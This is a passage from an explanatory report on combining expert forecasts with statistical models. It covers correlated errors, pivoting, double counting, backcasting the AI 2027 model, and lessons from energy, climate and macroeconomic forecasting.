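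Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is worth. Suppose $n$ unbiased sources have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$. The sum of the errors has $n$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average, which is the square of the standard deviation used earlier for the three methods:

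$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of $m$ independent sources has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent sources:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent sources. As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even a million such sources would count as fewer than 1.7.

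| Correlation of errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Correlations this high are common. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied forecasts up to four quarters ahead from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2023. They estimated a correlation between forecasters' errors of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five growth forecasts instead of using one reduced the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging fifteen reduced it by 18%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%.

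The variance formula doesn't require every pair of forecasters to have equally correlated errors. Diebold and colleagues proved that it still gives the average squared error of randomly chosen groups if $\rho$ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. They also describe a simple case in which each forecaster's error has a shared part and an individual part. Adding forecasters averages away only the individual parts. In AI forecasting, the shared part might be a change in the trend that nobody expected.

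*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, models each expert's forecast as a weighted average of cues plus random noise. In this model, two experts who use entirely different cues can still agree closely if the cues move together. Suppose one forecaster looks only at METR's time horizon and another only at the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.9, and each forecaster's noise has a quarter of the variance of the cue, their forecasts have a correlation of 0.9/1.25 = 0.72.

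This is a correlation between forecasts, but the formula for $m$ needs the correlation between errors. Two very accurate forecasters will agree because both are right. Researchers need many forecasts with known outcomes to estimate the correlation between errors. Economists have more than fifty years of them, but few long-range AI forecasts can be checked yet, so any value of $\rho$ for AI is itself a judgment.

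### Weights for a model and a crowd

A model and a crowd are unlikely to be equally accurate, and the correlation then affects how much weight each should get. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$ and the crowd's $\sigma_c$, the model's weight that minimises the variance of the combined error is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_c^2 - \rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_c}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_c^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_c}$$

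Suppose the model's date has a standard error of two years and the crowd's date has a standard error of three. If the errors are independent, the model gets 69% of the weight and the combined error is 1.7 years. With a correlation of 0.6, the model gets 93% and the combined error is still almost two years, so including the crowd's forecast barely reduces the error. Above a correlation of two thirds, the crowd's weight becomes negative. A negative weight is mathematically sound, but acting on it would be reckless when the correlation is a guess. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a fuller method that combines whole distributions from experts and models and allows for dependence between them.

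For yes-or-no events, the combined forecast should count shared evidence once. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines this problem for both events and quantities. In the simplest case, two forecasters start from even odds, see some of the same evidence, and then each see some independent evidence. Multiplying their final odds counts the shared evidence twice, and dividing the product by the odds based on the shared evidence alone corrects this. If both end at 70% (odds of 2.33) and the shared evidence alone would have taken them to 60% (odds of 1.5), the combined odds are 2.33²/1.5 = 3.6, or 78%. The combined forecast would be 70% if they shared all their evidence and 84% if they shared none.

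### Asking people what others will say

Forecasters rarely know how much of their evidence others also have, but they can guess what other people will forecast. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) therefore ask each person for their own forecast and an estimate of everyone else's average forecast. They then use the difference between the two to separate shared from private information, a procedure they call pivoting.

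A simple model shows why the second number helps. Suppose shared information points to a value $s$, private information is right on average, and each person gives the private part a weight of $v$. With a large crowd and a true value of $\theta$, the average forecast is $\bar f = (1-v)s + v\theta$. When people guess the others' average, they know $s$ but have to use their own forecast in place of the others' private information. The average guess is therefore $\bar g = (1-v)s + v\bar f$, and subtracting gives

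$$\bar f - \bar g = v\,(\theta - \bar f)$$

The true value lies beyond the average forecast $\bar f$, on the side away from the average guess $\bar g$. Minimal pivoting, the simplest version, moves the forecast by $\bar f - \bar g$. This doesn't overshoot in the model because $v$ can't exceed 1.

Suppose forecasters all know a trend that puts a milestone 48 months away, and their private estimates average 36 months, which is the correct answer. If they weight the trend and their private estimates equally, their average forecast is 42 months, and their average guess of what others will forecast is 45. Minimal pivoting moves the average forecast away from that guess by the 3-month difference between them, to 39 months, which halves the error.

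Palley reports three experiments in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, one in a controlled setting and two on real-world questions. They suggest that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the crowd's average. In an experiment on the bias of coins, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50% and less when near 0 or 100%. That limits its use for unlikely events such as wars. Rilling (2024) proposes a more aggressive correction in *Neutral Pivoting*.

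AI surveys could easily add the second question. But pivoting works only if people have private information that is right on average. If the whole panel relies on METR's data and little else, the two averages will be nearly the same, and the method will barely change the forecast even if the trend is about to change.

### Factors that everyone leaves out

Trying to avoid double counting can lead to the opposite error, in which each side leaves a factor to the other. In the pause example, a modeller might publish 37.5% and expect readers to allow for a pause. A crowd that thinks it should judge only technical feasibility might also say 37.5%. The average is then 37.5%, although everyone may agree that a pause has a 20% chance and that the right answer is 30%.

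Dividing the work is sensible if someone does each part. For example, economic growth experts can leave out climate damage if a climate model adds it later. But a part can be missed if the documentation is wrong. The documentation for the AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts wrongly implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, so a careful reader would have added no delay for these and ended up with a forecast that left them out.

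An unstated condition can cause the same error. The LEAP experts' median year for AGI, 2050, assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert saw a 20% chance that they won't. Using 2050 as an unconditional median ignores that chance. With it included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 80% × 50% = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast and interpolates between the published dates.

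Omission and double counting can also cancel each other out. A forecaster who counts breakthroughs twice and forgets the possibility of a pause may still arrive at a reasonable date, so a plausible result is weak evidence that the calculation is sound.

### A written list of what each source includes

The cheapest check is a list of the main factors, with a column for each source. For a combination of a trend, a model and a crowd it might look like this:

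| Factor | Trend | Model | Crowd | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past breakthroughs | yes | through the trend | probably | add only a change in their frequency |
| AI's current help with research | yes | yes | probably | remove it from the trend before projecting |
| A government pause | no | no | yes, at 20% | don't discount the crowd's forecast again |
| A blockade of Taiwan | no | no | unknown | ask the crowd |
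| AI's future help with hardware research | no | no | unknown | ask the crowd, then add it once |

An item with two "yes" entries in its row may be double counted, and an item with none may have been omitted. The list works best if the modeller and the forecasters fill in their own columns before they see each other's.

However, people often don't know what their intuitions include, and the AI Futures Project's documentation shows that a written account can be wrong. Yes-or-no entries also don't show partial overlap. For example, a crowd may have considered a pause but given it only half the weight it would on reflection. The list covers causes, so it can also miss shared evidence, such as when two sources include different factors but depend on the same METR data.

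### Asking for forecasts before showing the model

Forecasters who have seen a model's result tend to move towards it. Suppose a panel would have said 20%, but sees a model's 60% and settles on 40%. If a modeller then averages the panel's 40% with the model's 60%, the result is 50%, which gives the model three quarters of the weight instead of the intended half. The modeller can get both the 20% and the 40% by asking the panel for a forecast before and after showing it the model's result. The modeller can then pool the 20% with the model's 60%, or use the 40% alone as the panel's combined view.

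The AI Futures Project did something similar when it tested its earlier model. Before looking at what the corrected model implied about the past, it collected six estimates of how much previous AI systems had sped up research. This kept the model's result from influencing the estimates directly, but two of the six came from Lifland and Kokotajlo, who knew the model well.

The check measures how much one viewing of a model changes forecasters' minds. Its main weakness is that it can't remove what they learned from the same model, or a similar one, months earlier. Asking forecasters which models and trends they already know would at least let the modeller compare those who know them with those who don't.

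### Paired conditional questions

To find out whether a crowd has already allowed for a pause, the modeller can ask its members for four probabilities: the chance of the milestone overall, the chance of a pause, and the chance of the milestone with and without a pause. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 30% chance overall and a pause a 20% chance, then gives the milestone a 0% chance with a pause and a 30% chance without one. The last three answers imply an overall chance of 24%, so the forecaster probably ignored the pause when giving the first answer. If the forecaster instead says 37.5% without a pause, the four answers are consistent and the overall 30% needs no further discount for a pause.

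The modeller should check each person's answers separately, because a panel's medians can fail the test even if every member passes it. Asking the questions in different orders, or some time apart, also helps, because someone who sees all four together may adjust the last answer to make them add up.

The questions cover only the factors the modeller thought of, and covering even four takes far more answers than most panels would give. A forecaster could also give consistent answers based on borrowed evidence, and would pass perfectly by copying every number from a published model.

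### Backcasting

Backcasting means running a model over past years and comparing the result with what happened. It can reveal errors like one in the code for the *AI 2027* model. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. The code interpolated between those figures on a logarithmic scale, so the speed-up halfway was $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5}$, or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the amount above 1, which gives $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5}$, or about 1.9.

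When titotal ran the model backwards, the speed-up from AI fell below 1 for earlier years, which makes no sense because it would mean that AI had slowed research down. According to the forecasters' reply, fixing the bug moved the median arrival of a superhuman coder back by about nine months. They hadn't backcast the model before publishing it. The corrected version of the accelerating curve fitted past horizons much better, which they attributed to luck.

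This bug exaggerated a feedback without counting it twice, but a backcast can expose double counting in the same way if the error is large enough. In the calibration example, the model's horizons grow 20% too fast, which would shorten METR's post-2023 doubling time from 131 days to 109. That is still inside METR's interval, so the data could not rule it out. The forecasters also say they would not require a close fit, because METR's trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

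Backcasting is even weaker for rare events. If a model counts a 5% yearly risk of a pause twice, the chance it assigns to five years without a pause falls from 77% to 60%, so five such years provide little evidence about whether the risk was double counted. Modellers also usually know the past data when they choose their parameters, so a good fit may only reflect hindsight.

### Removing one source at a time

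The last check is to recompute the forecast without each source in turn. Suppose a trend model and a crowd forecast both give 2029, and a survey based on other evidence gives 2035. The average is 2031. Dropping the survey changes it to 2029, and dropping just the trend model or just the crowd forecast changes it to 2032.

If the crowd has copied the model, there are only two separate forecasts, and their average is 2032. Removing one copy barely changes the result because the other remains, so the survey seems to matter most and the other two seem to matter equally. The modeller has to remove suspected copies together, which here moves the date to 2035 and shows that the earlier dates depend entirely on the trend.

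Removing a piece of evidence from every source that uses it is better still. A modeller can refit the equations without METR's data, or turn off each source of acceleration separately, as critics wanted the *AI 2027* forecasters to do. This is much harder with people. A forecaster who has followed METR's results for two years can try to say what they would believe without them, but the answer is another judgment that nobody can check.

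## What energy and climate forecasting shows

Energy and climate researchers have combined judgment with models for much longer than AI forecasters have, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check. Over periods of up to ten years, simple trend models have mostly predicted the cost of energy technologies better than experts have, but both underestimated progress. For projections over centuries, which nobody can check yet, climate economists have developed an unusually thorough method for combining judgment with models.

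### Expert cost estimates in energy models

An energy system model finds the cheapest way to meet demand, given each technology's cost and limits such as a cap on emissions. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, describe how expert judgment enters such models. Experts give a probability distribution for a technology's future cost at each of several levels of research funding. The system model converts these costs into outcomes such as emissions, which governments can compare when they decide what to fund. Experts can also supply inputs other than technology costs. *Regional impacts on decarbonisation under evolving financing conditions for energy technologies* surveyed people at central banks and other institutions about future interest rates, which matter because wind and solar farms cost a lot to build and little to run.

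Because the model picks the cheapest option, a small change in cost can change its results completely. Suppose experts think a new technology is equally likely to cost $30, $50 or $70 per megawatt-hour in 2035, when its rival will cost $45. If the model uses only the middle estimate, it never builds the new technology. If it is run on all three estimates, it builds the technology in one of the three cases, and the average cost of electricity falls from $45 to $40. To capture this effect, *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems* uses a deliberately simple model that can run hundreds or thousands of cost combinations while holding everything else fixed.

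Errors in the inputs also affect the results. *Clean technology cost projections* warns that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic, which can steer investment towards less effective technologies.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Modellers who don't want to rely on experts can extrapolate past costs. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If $c$ is cost, $x$ cumulative production and $t$ time, the two laws are

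$$c = a\,x^{-\omega} \quad \text{(Wright)}, \qquad c = b\,e^{-\mu t} \quad \text{(Moore)}$$

The fall in cost per doubling of production, called the learning rate, is $1 - 2^{-\omega}$. It is 20% when $\omega$ is 0.32.

If production grows at a steady rate $g$, cumulative production is proportional to $e^{gt}$, and Wright's law becomes Moore's law with $\mu = \omega g$. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate changes. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every two years with a 20% learning rate, and then starts doubling every year. Ten years later, Moore's law predicts a cost of 33% of its starting level, and Wright's law predicts 11%.

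Past data barely distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) describes the same result as roughly a tie between Wright's law and Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors were highly correlated, even though its forecasts from Wright's law used later production figures that a real forecaster would not have had.

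AI forecasters face a similar choice. They can extrapolate METR's time horizon by date, which resembles Moore's law, or tie it to compute, which resembles Wright's law. As long as compute grows steadily, agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for either.

### Models against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared these laws with expert surveys from 2007 to 2016. They generated forecasts from various past years using four models, some based on installed capacity and some on time. They then checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. Only six energy technologies had both survey forecasts and cost data.

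The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But both methods' medians were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies, social change and market forces altered the whole energy sector.

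Six technologies make a small sample. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be an 11% chance that at least five of the six were too high. The technologies' costs also tend to move together, so they provide fewer than six independent tests. The researchers say the result does not show that models are better in most cases.

Averaging the two methods could not have removed this shared error. Where both forecasts were too high and the experts' was further off, the average would have been less accurate than the model's forecast alone.

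Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The models predicted lower costs than the experts for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones, so actual costs in 2030 will be a further test of both methods.

Ranges can also be too wide. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares two ways of forecasting one part of the cost of renewables in different countries. One lets each country's costs drift independently, and the other forecasts a global average and each country's deviation from it. Their central forecasts were about equally accurate, but the first method overstated the uncertainty.

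### The wind surveys

In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 experts for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016). By 2019, the cost of electricity had fallen 28–36% from its 2014 level for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind. The median expert had expected much smaller falls, even in a low-cost scenario that actual costs were supposed to have only a 10% chance of falling below. Berkeley Lab, reviewing its own survey, concluded that the experts "got it wrong".

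Extrapolation would have done no better than the experts. Onshore wind had a long-run learning rate of 10–20%, but between 2014 and 2019 the rate was 35–46%. Offshore costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, so a learning curve would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts misjudged how fast costs would fall, but they correctly expected a fall, which shows that judgment can help when a trend is about to reverse.

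The rapid fall came partly from governments replacing fixed payments with auctions, which put pressure on costs, and partly from turbines growing faster than the experts had expected. Cheaper finance and materials also helped, but they explain only a little of the error for onshore wind. The organisers had asked respondents to ignore such economic changes, so part of the apparent error comes from comparing a conditional forecast with an unconditional outcome.

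For onshore wind, experts with broad knowledge of markets or whole wind systems made more accurate forecasts than specialists in components. For offshore wind, those the organisers had identified beforehand as leading experts were more accurate than the others. The more accurate forecasts also tended to have a wider gap between the median and low-cost scenarios. Whether someone worked in industry, government or a university made no measurable difference to accuracy.

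The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. The new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones, mainly because the experts were starting from much lower costs. They expected roughly the same percentage reductions as in 2015. Their onshore forecasts implied a learning rate of 13%, back within the historical range.

Anyone who uses an old AI survey as a model input should also treat the starting cost of a training run separately from its expected growth rate. Current data can replace an outdated starting cost, but deciding whether the growth rate was also wrong requires a new judgment, because a few fast years could reflect either a lasting change or a temporary one. The 2015 wind survey offered a default starting cost, which may have anchored the answers, so in 2020 the organisers made respondents supply their own.

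Experts have been too cautious about solar power as well. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists about the price of solar modules. Only seven thought it more likely than not that any type would reach $0.30 per watt by 2030. Prices fell below that level years before 2030.

Making every technology forecast more optimistic would be a mistake. Trancik and colleagues note that forecasters have overestimated nuclear energy and power from plant material with carbon capture. Successful technologies also attract more follow-up studies, which can make expert pessimism look more common than it is.

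### Better questions for experts

Trancik and colleagues suggest that experts may dwell on obstacles and struggle to picture how small improvements accumulate. One remedy they discuss is to show experts how cost could change with time and experience before asking for a forecast. Another is to ask specialists only about what they know. For example, a chemist can estimate how much energy a carbon-capture material will need, and an engineering model can convert that estimate into a cost.

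In a different proposal, technical experts and experts on adoption and public policy contribute to a forecast in turn. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is encouraging because technology forecasters are often overconfident, but whether the wider ranges are better depends on how often they contain the outcome.

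*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues tested in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each project has to be customised, and the modeller looks up the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. That is a good result, but wide ranges overlap more easily, and researchers already knew how these technologies had turned out.

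AI forecasters could try something similar. Experts may be better at judging whether a computer can check the results of a task, or whether the task needs physical experiments, than at predicting when AI will master it. A modeller could then apply the rate of progress measured on similar tasks. Before relying on the method, the modeller would need to test it on tasks not used to measure that rate.

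Even with a good estimate of a learning rate, forecasters must decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* shows that reasonable assumptions about this can produce very different forecasts from the same learning rate for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Suppose manufacturers have built 1 gigawatt of one design and 9 gigawatts of another, and now add 9 gigawatts of the first. With a 20% learning rate, the first design's cost falls by 52% if only its own production counts as experience, but by 19% if production of both designs counts equally. Asking experts for a more precise learning rate would not settle which assumption is right.

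### Growth projections to 2300

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long, the calculation needs projections of population, income and emissions for two to three centuries. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of such projections from the research institute Resources for the Future.

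The income projections start with an econometric model by Müller, Stock and Watson, fitted to data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It simulates 2,000 futures, each with a path of income per person for every country until 2300. A committee of the US National Academies had warned that historical data alone probably can't show how much growth might vary over centuries, and recommended adding formal expert judgment.

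Ten economists therefore gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Asking about every country would have taken too long, and the economists would have struggled to account for the links between countries. The interviewers did not show the economists the model's results, so the model could not influence their answers directly.

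Rennert and colleagues used the answers to change the model's results in three steps:

1. They capped extreme growth. A country growing at 5% a year until 2300 would become more than 800,000 times as rich. The caps came from the fastest and slowest growth on record over each length of time and, for the very long run, from the survey, which gave limits of −0.88% and 5.1% a year. According to Rennert and colleagues, this affected less than 1% of the values at each end.
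2. They set target distributions for OECD income by averaging the experts' probabilities with the model's. The experts' weight rose steadily from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, which makes it about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100. If the model gave a 10% chance of income above some level in 2100 and the experts gave 2%, the target would be 6.7%.
3. They reweighted the 2,000 futures to match the targets, going through the target years repeatedly until all of them fitted.

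Apart from the caps, the income paths stayed the same and only their probabilities changed. From 2200 onwards, the distribution of OECD growth therefore comes from the experts. The econometric model still determines how countries differ and how income changes over time in each path. The experts expected lower growth than the model projected in all four years, with narrower ranges.

Giving experts more weight over longer periods seems sensible, because a statistical model fitted to the past century may miss changes that economists can imagine. The checks on energy costs mostly favoured models, but they covered ten years at most, so they provide no direct evidence for or against relying on experts for forecasts of 2200.

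### Weighting experts by performance

The survey used a method that Roger Cooke developed, known as the classical model. Experts first give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for calibration questions whose answers the interviewers know. In the long run, an accurate expert should see 5% of the answers fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. If $s_i$ are the observed shares, $p_i$ the expected ones and $N$ the number of questions, the test statistic is

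$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least as large as theirs. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom approximates this probability. The economists answered 11 questions. An economist would score 0.71 if one correct answer fell below their range and the other ten fell inside it, five on each side of their median. The score would be 0.025 if two correct answers fell below the range, three fell above it, and six fell inside it, three on each side of the median.

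An expert could also be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the method multiplies accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with an accuracy score below 0.05 get no weight in the version used for the growth survey. The others get weights proportional to the product:

| | Accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Expert 6 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 23% |
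| Expert 7 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 3% |
| Expert 3 | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0% |
| All nine scored experts, equal weights | 0.37 | 0.27 | – |
| Six experts, performance weights | 0.49 | 0.46 | – |

Performance weighting made the combined forecast more informative without making it less accurate on these questions. The cut-off with the best combined score would have put all the weight on Expert 1. Rennert and colleagues chose the usual cut-off instead, so that the result would not depend entirely on one person.

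These economists did unusually well. In a review of 49 panels, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) found that 75% of 530 experts scored below 0.05. Performance weights have also done better than equal weights in studies that set the weights with some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest.

Eleven questions are still a small sample. When Rennert and colleagues shuffled the economists' answers at random among them, about 64% of the shuffled panels had a best accuracy score at least as high as the real panel's. Luck may therefore explain much of a top score, though it less readily explains a very low one. Questions with known answers also cannot show who is best at forecasting income in 2300.

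AI forecasters could use this method now, since panels such as LEAP ask many questions about the near future. Scores on those questions would help identify overconfident forecasters. Using the scores to weight forecasts of AGI would require a further assumption, because someone who predicts next year's benchmark results well may have no special insight into 2040.

One expert's answers on economic growth included events that would end civilisation. Rennert and colleagues left these answers out because such events were beyond the survey's scope and the answers greatly distorted the combined distribution. A modeller of AI progress would find such an exclusion harder to justify, since some forecasters consider an AI catastrophe a serious possibility. It would be better to ask separately for the probability of a catastrophe.

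### Climate damage that experts could not leave out

The calculation of the social cost of carbon subtracts climate damage from income in a later step. To avoid double counting, the interviewers asked the economists to forecast growth without further climate change or new climate policy. Two of the ten gave adjusted percentiles, and the adjustments were generally minor. Several others said climate change was a main reason for their low-growth forecasts but they couldn't separate it from everything else. They considered their original answers suitable for the purpose.

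The low-growth futures may therefore include climate damage that the calculation subtracts again. If such damage lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, it lowers income in 2100 by about 8%. Subtracting it a second time brings the loss to 15%. The real overlap may be smaller, but low-growth futures contribute a lot to the estimated social cost of carbon.

Experts evidently do not always leave a factor out of their forecasts when told to. A panel forecasting AI progress may have the same difficulty if a modeller asks it to assume that governments never restrict training.

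### Forecasting emissions together with policy

Rennert and colleagues asked a second panel of ten experts to forecast emissions, taking into account their own expectations of future policy. They called this case "Evolving Policies". Each expert estimated emissions for five dates from 2050 to 2300. For carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, they also gave separate estimates for five levels of income. The organisers then ran a climate model on each expert's answers and let the expert revise them after seeing the resulting temperatures.

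Asking experts about several income levels revealed links between growth and emissions that a single forecast would have hidden. Many experts thought slow growth would reduce emissions directly but also weaken climate policy and delay cleaner technology. Several thought fast growth would raise emissions until at least 2050 and then probably lead to rapid decarbonisation.

In the combined forecast, median emissions fall by about half by 2100, warming reaches nearly 2.6°C, and the chance of staying below 2°C is roughly 20%. Assuming median economic growth, individual experts' median forecasts for emissions in 2050 ranged from a fall of more than 50% to a rise of more than 30%.

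The procedure also simplified some links. Each simulated future kept the same percentile of fossil and industrial emissions throughout, so a future with unusually high emissions for its income in 2050 stayed unusually high until 2300, and no change in government policy could move it to a lower percentile. Carbon dioxide removal was sampled independently of emissions, although some experts expected governments to adjust one to the other. According to Rennert and colleagues, accounting for that link would narrow the range of net emissions.

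### Baselines that assume current law

Official energy projections often hold policy fixed. The US Energy Information Administration's reference case, for example, generally assumes that current laws and regulations stay in place. This gives legislators a clear baseline for judging a new bill, but when laws are likely to change, it is not a forecast of what will happen.

For the same reason, simply comparing such a model's projection with the outcome doesn't measure its accuracy. Suppose a baseline projects emissions of 5 billion tons and the actual figure is 4 billion. If rerunning the model with the laws governments actually passed gives 4.4 billion, 0.6 billion of the error comes from policy and 0.4 billion from everything else. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of the fastest feasible development would need the same adjustment if a government slowed AI down.

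A set of scenarios can also imply a policy forecast that nobody intended. In its earlier estimates of the social cost of carbon, the US government gave equal probability to five scenarios, only one of which represented future climate policy. This implied a 20% chance of future climate policy, though no one had asked experts whether that was reasonable.

The investor network Principles for Responsible Investment commissioned the Inevitable Policy Response, which uses expert judgment to predict which climate policies governments will adopt and when, then runs energy and land-use models on those predictions. The policy predictions and the modeled effects of the policies need separate scores, because an emissions forecast could be accurate only because errors in the two cancel out.

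Policy can speed up a technology as well as delay it. For example, support for renewables probably helped their costs fall faster than experts and models had predicted.

### Where the analogy with AI is weak

Energy forecasters often have decades of cost data, whereas METR's time-horizon trend starts in 2019. A simple version of Moore's law shows how much this matters. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity changes each year by a constant drift plus an independent shock with a standard deviation of $K$. A forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ years of data and projects it $\tau$ years ahead. Future shocks add a variance of $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift has a variance of $K^2/m$, and multiplying the drift by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

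$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

| Years ahead | Standard error with 6 years of data | Standard error with 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 $K$ | 1.0 $K$ |
| 5 | 3.0 $K$ | 2.4 $K$ |
| 10 | 5.2 $K$ | 3.5 $K$ |

A short history hardly affects a one-year forecast but makes the ten-year error almost 50% larger. Testing more AI systems from the same six years would not help much, because in this model the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. The forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from very few changes, so the calculated range may be too narrow.

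The difference in feedback is harder to correct. Energy technologies have feedback too, since lower costs increase sales and more production lowers costs further. If a 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by $\varepsilon$ per cent, Wright's law gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto c^{-\varepsilon} \propto x^{\varepsilon\omega}$$

The percentage growth rate of cumulative production falls over time if $\varepsilon\omega$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With a 20% learning rate, it rises only if a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than about 3%, and even then market size eventually limits the acceleration.

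Unlike solar panels, AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. This feedback doesn't depend on sales alone, and before 2025 it was too weak to affect the data much. An energy-style learning curve fitted to data from those years would therefore be of little use for predicting how strong the feedback will become. Forecasters have to use expert judgment to estimate that, although the energy record doesn't show how accurate experts are about a technology that speeds up its own development.

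## What economic, business and epidemic forecasting shows

Energy researchers could compare expert surveys and models with actual costs for only six technologies. Economists get new results every quarter, epidemiologists every week, and companies every month for thousands of products. These fields have therefore tested combinations of judgment and models far more often, mostly over periods of a few weeks to three years.

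### Long-run surveys as an anchor

Economists often forecast with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from recent values of itself and all the others. A VAR with ten variables and four past quarters has 41 coefficients in every equation, so chance patterns in a few decades of data can easily distort them. Its forecasts also drift back towards each variable's average over the whole data set. For US inflation, that average included the 1970s, so VARs kept predicting a return to high inflation long after it had fallen.

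*Evaluating Real-Time VAR Forecasts with an Informative Democratic Prior* (Wright, 2010) corrected this with the Blue Chip survey, in which professional forecasters predict economic averages five to ten years ahead. Bayesian estimation starts with a belief about each parameter, called a prior, and revises it with data. Wright centred the prior for each variable's long-run mean on the survey forecast. He called this prior democratic because it comes from survey respondents.

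A model with one variable shows why this matters more at longer horizons. If $\mu$ is the long-run mean and $\phi$ the share of any deviation that remains after a quarter, the forecast $h$ quarters ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \mu + \phi^h\,(y_t - \mu)$$

Suppose inflation is 3%, its historical average is 4%, the survey's long-run forecast is 2.5%, and $\phi$ is 0.8. One quarter ahead, the forecast is 3.2% using the historical average and 2.9% using the survey's long-run forecast. Eight quarters ahead, the forecasts are 3.8% and 2.6%.

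Wright tested the method on forecasts from 1984 to early 2009, using only the data available at each date. The table shows how much the survey prior reduced the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, compared with an ordinary VAR:

| Variable | Current quarter | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 9% | 35% | 45% |
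| Inflation (consumer prices) | 8% | 25% | 34% |
| Economic growth | 14% | 12% | 3% |
| Three-month interest rate | 30% | 13% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 6% | 1% | −3% |

Most of the improvement in the inflation forecasts came from reducing a persistent overprediction. Eight quarters ahead, the ordinary VAR overpredicted inflation, as measured by the GDP deflator, by 1.9 percentage points on average, and the survey version by 0.6. A VAR that discarded all but the latest ten years of data was much less accurate than the survey version, with a typical error of 2.07 points at that horizon compared with 1.33.

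The results in the table depend on how much weight the model gives the prior, and Wright set that weight by hand. He therefore also chose the weight using data up to 1990 and tested it on later forecasts. The error for the GDP deflator eight quarters ahead still fell by about 40%, but the improvement in growth forecasts at that horizon almost disappeared.

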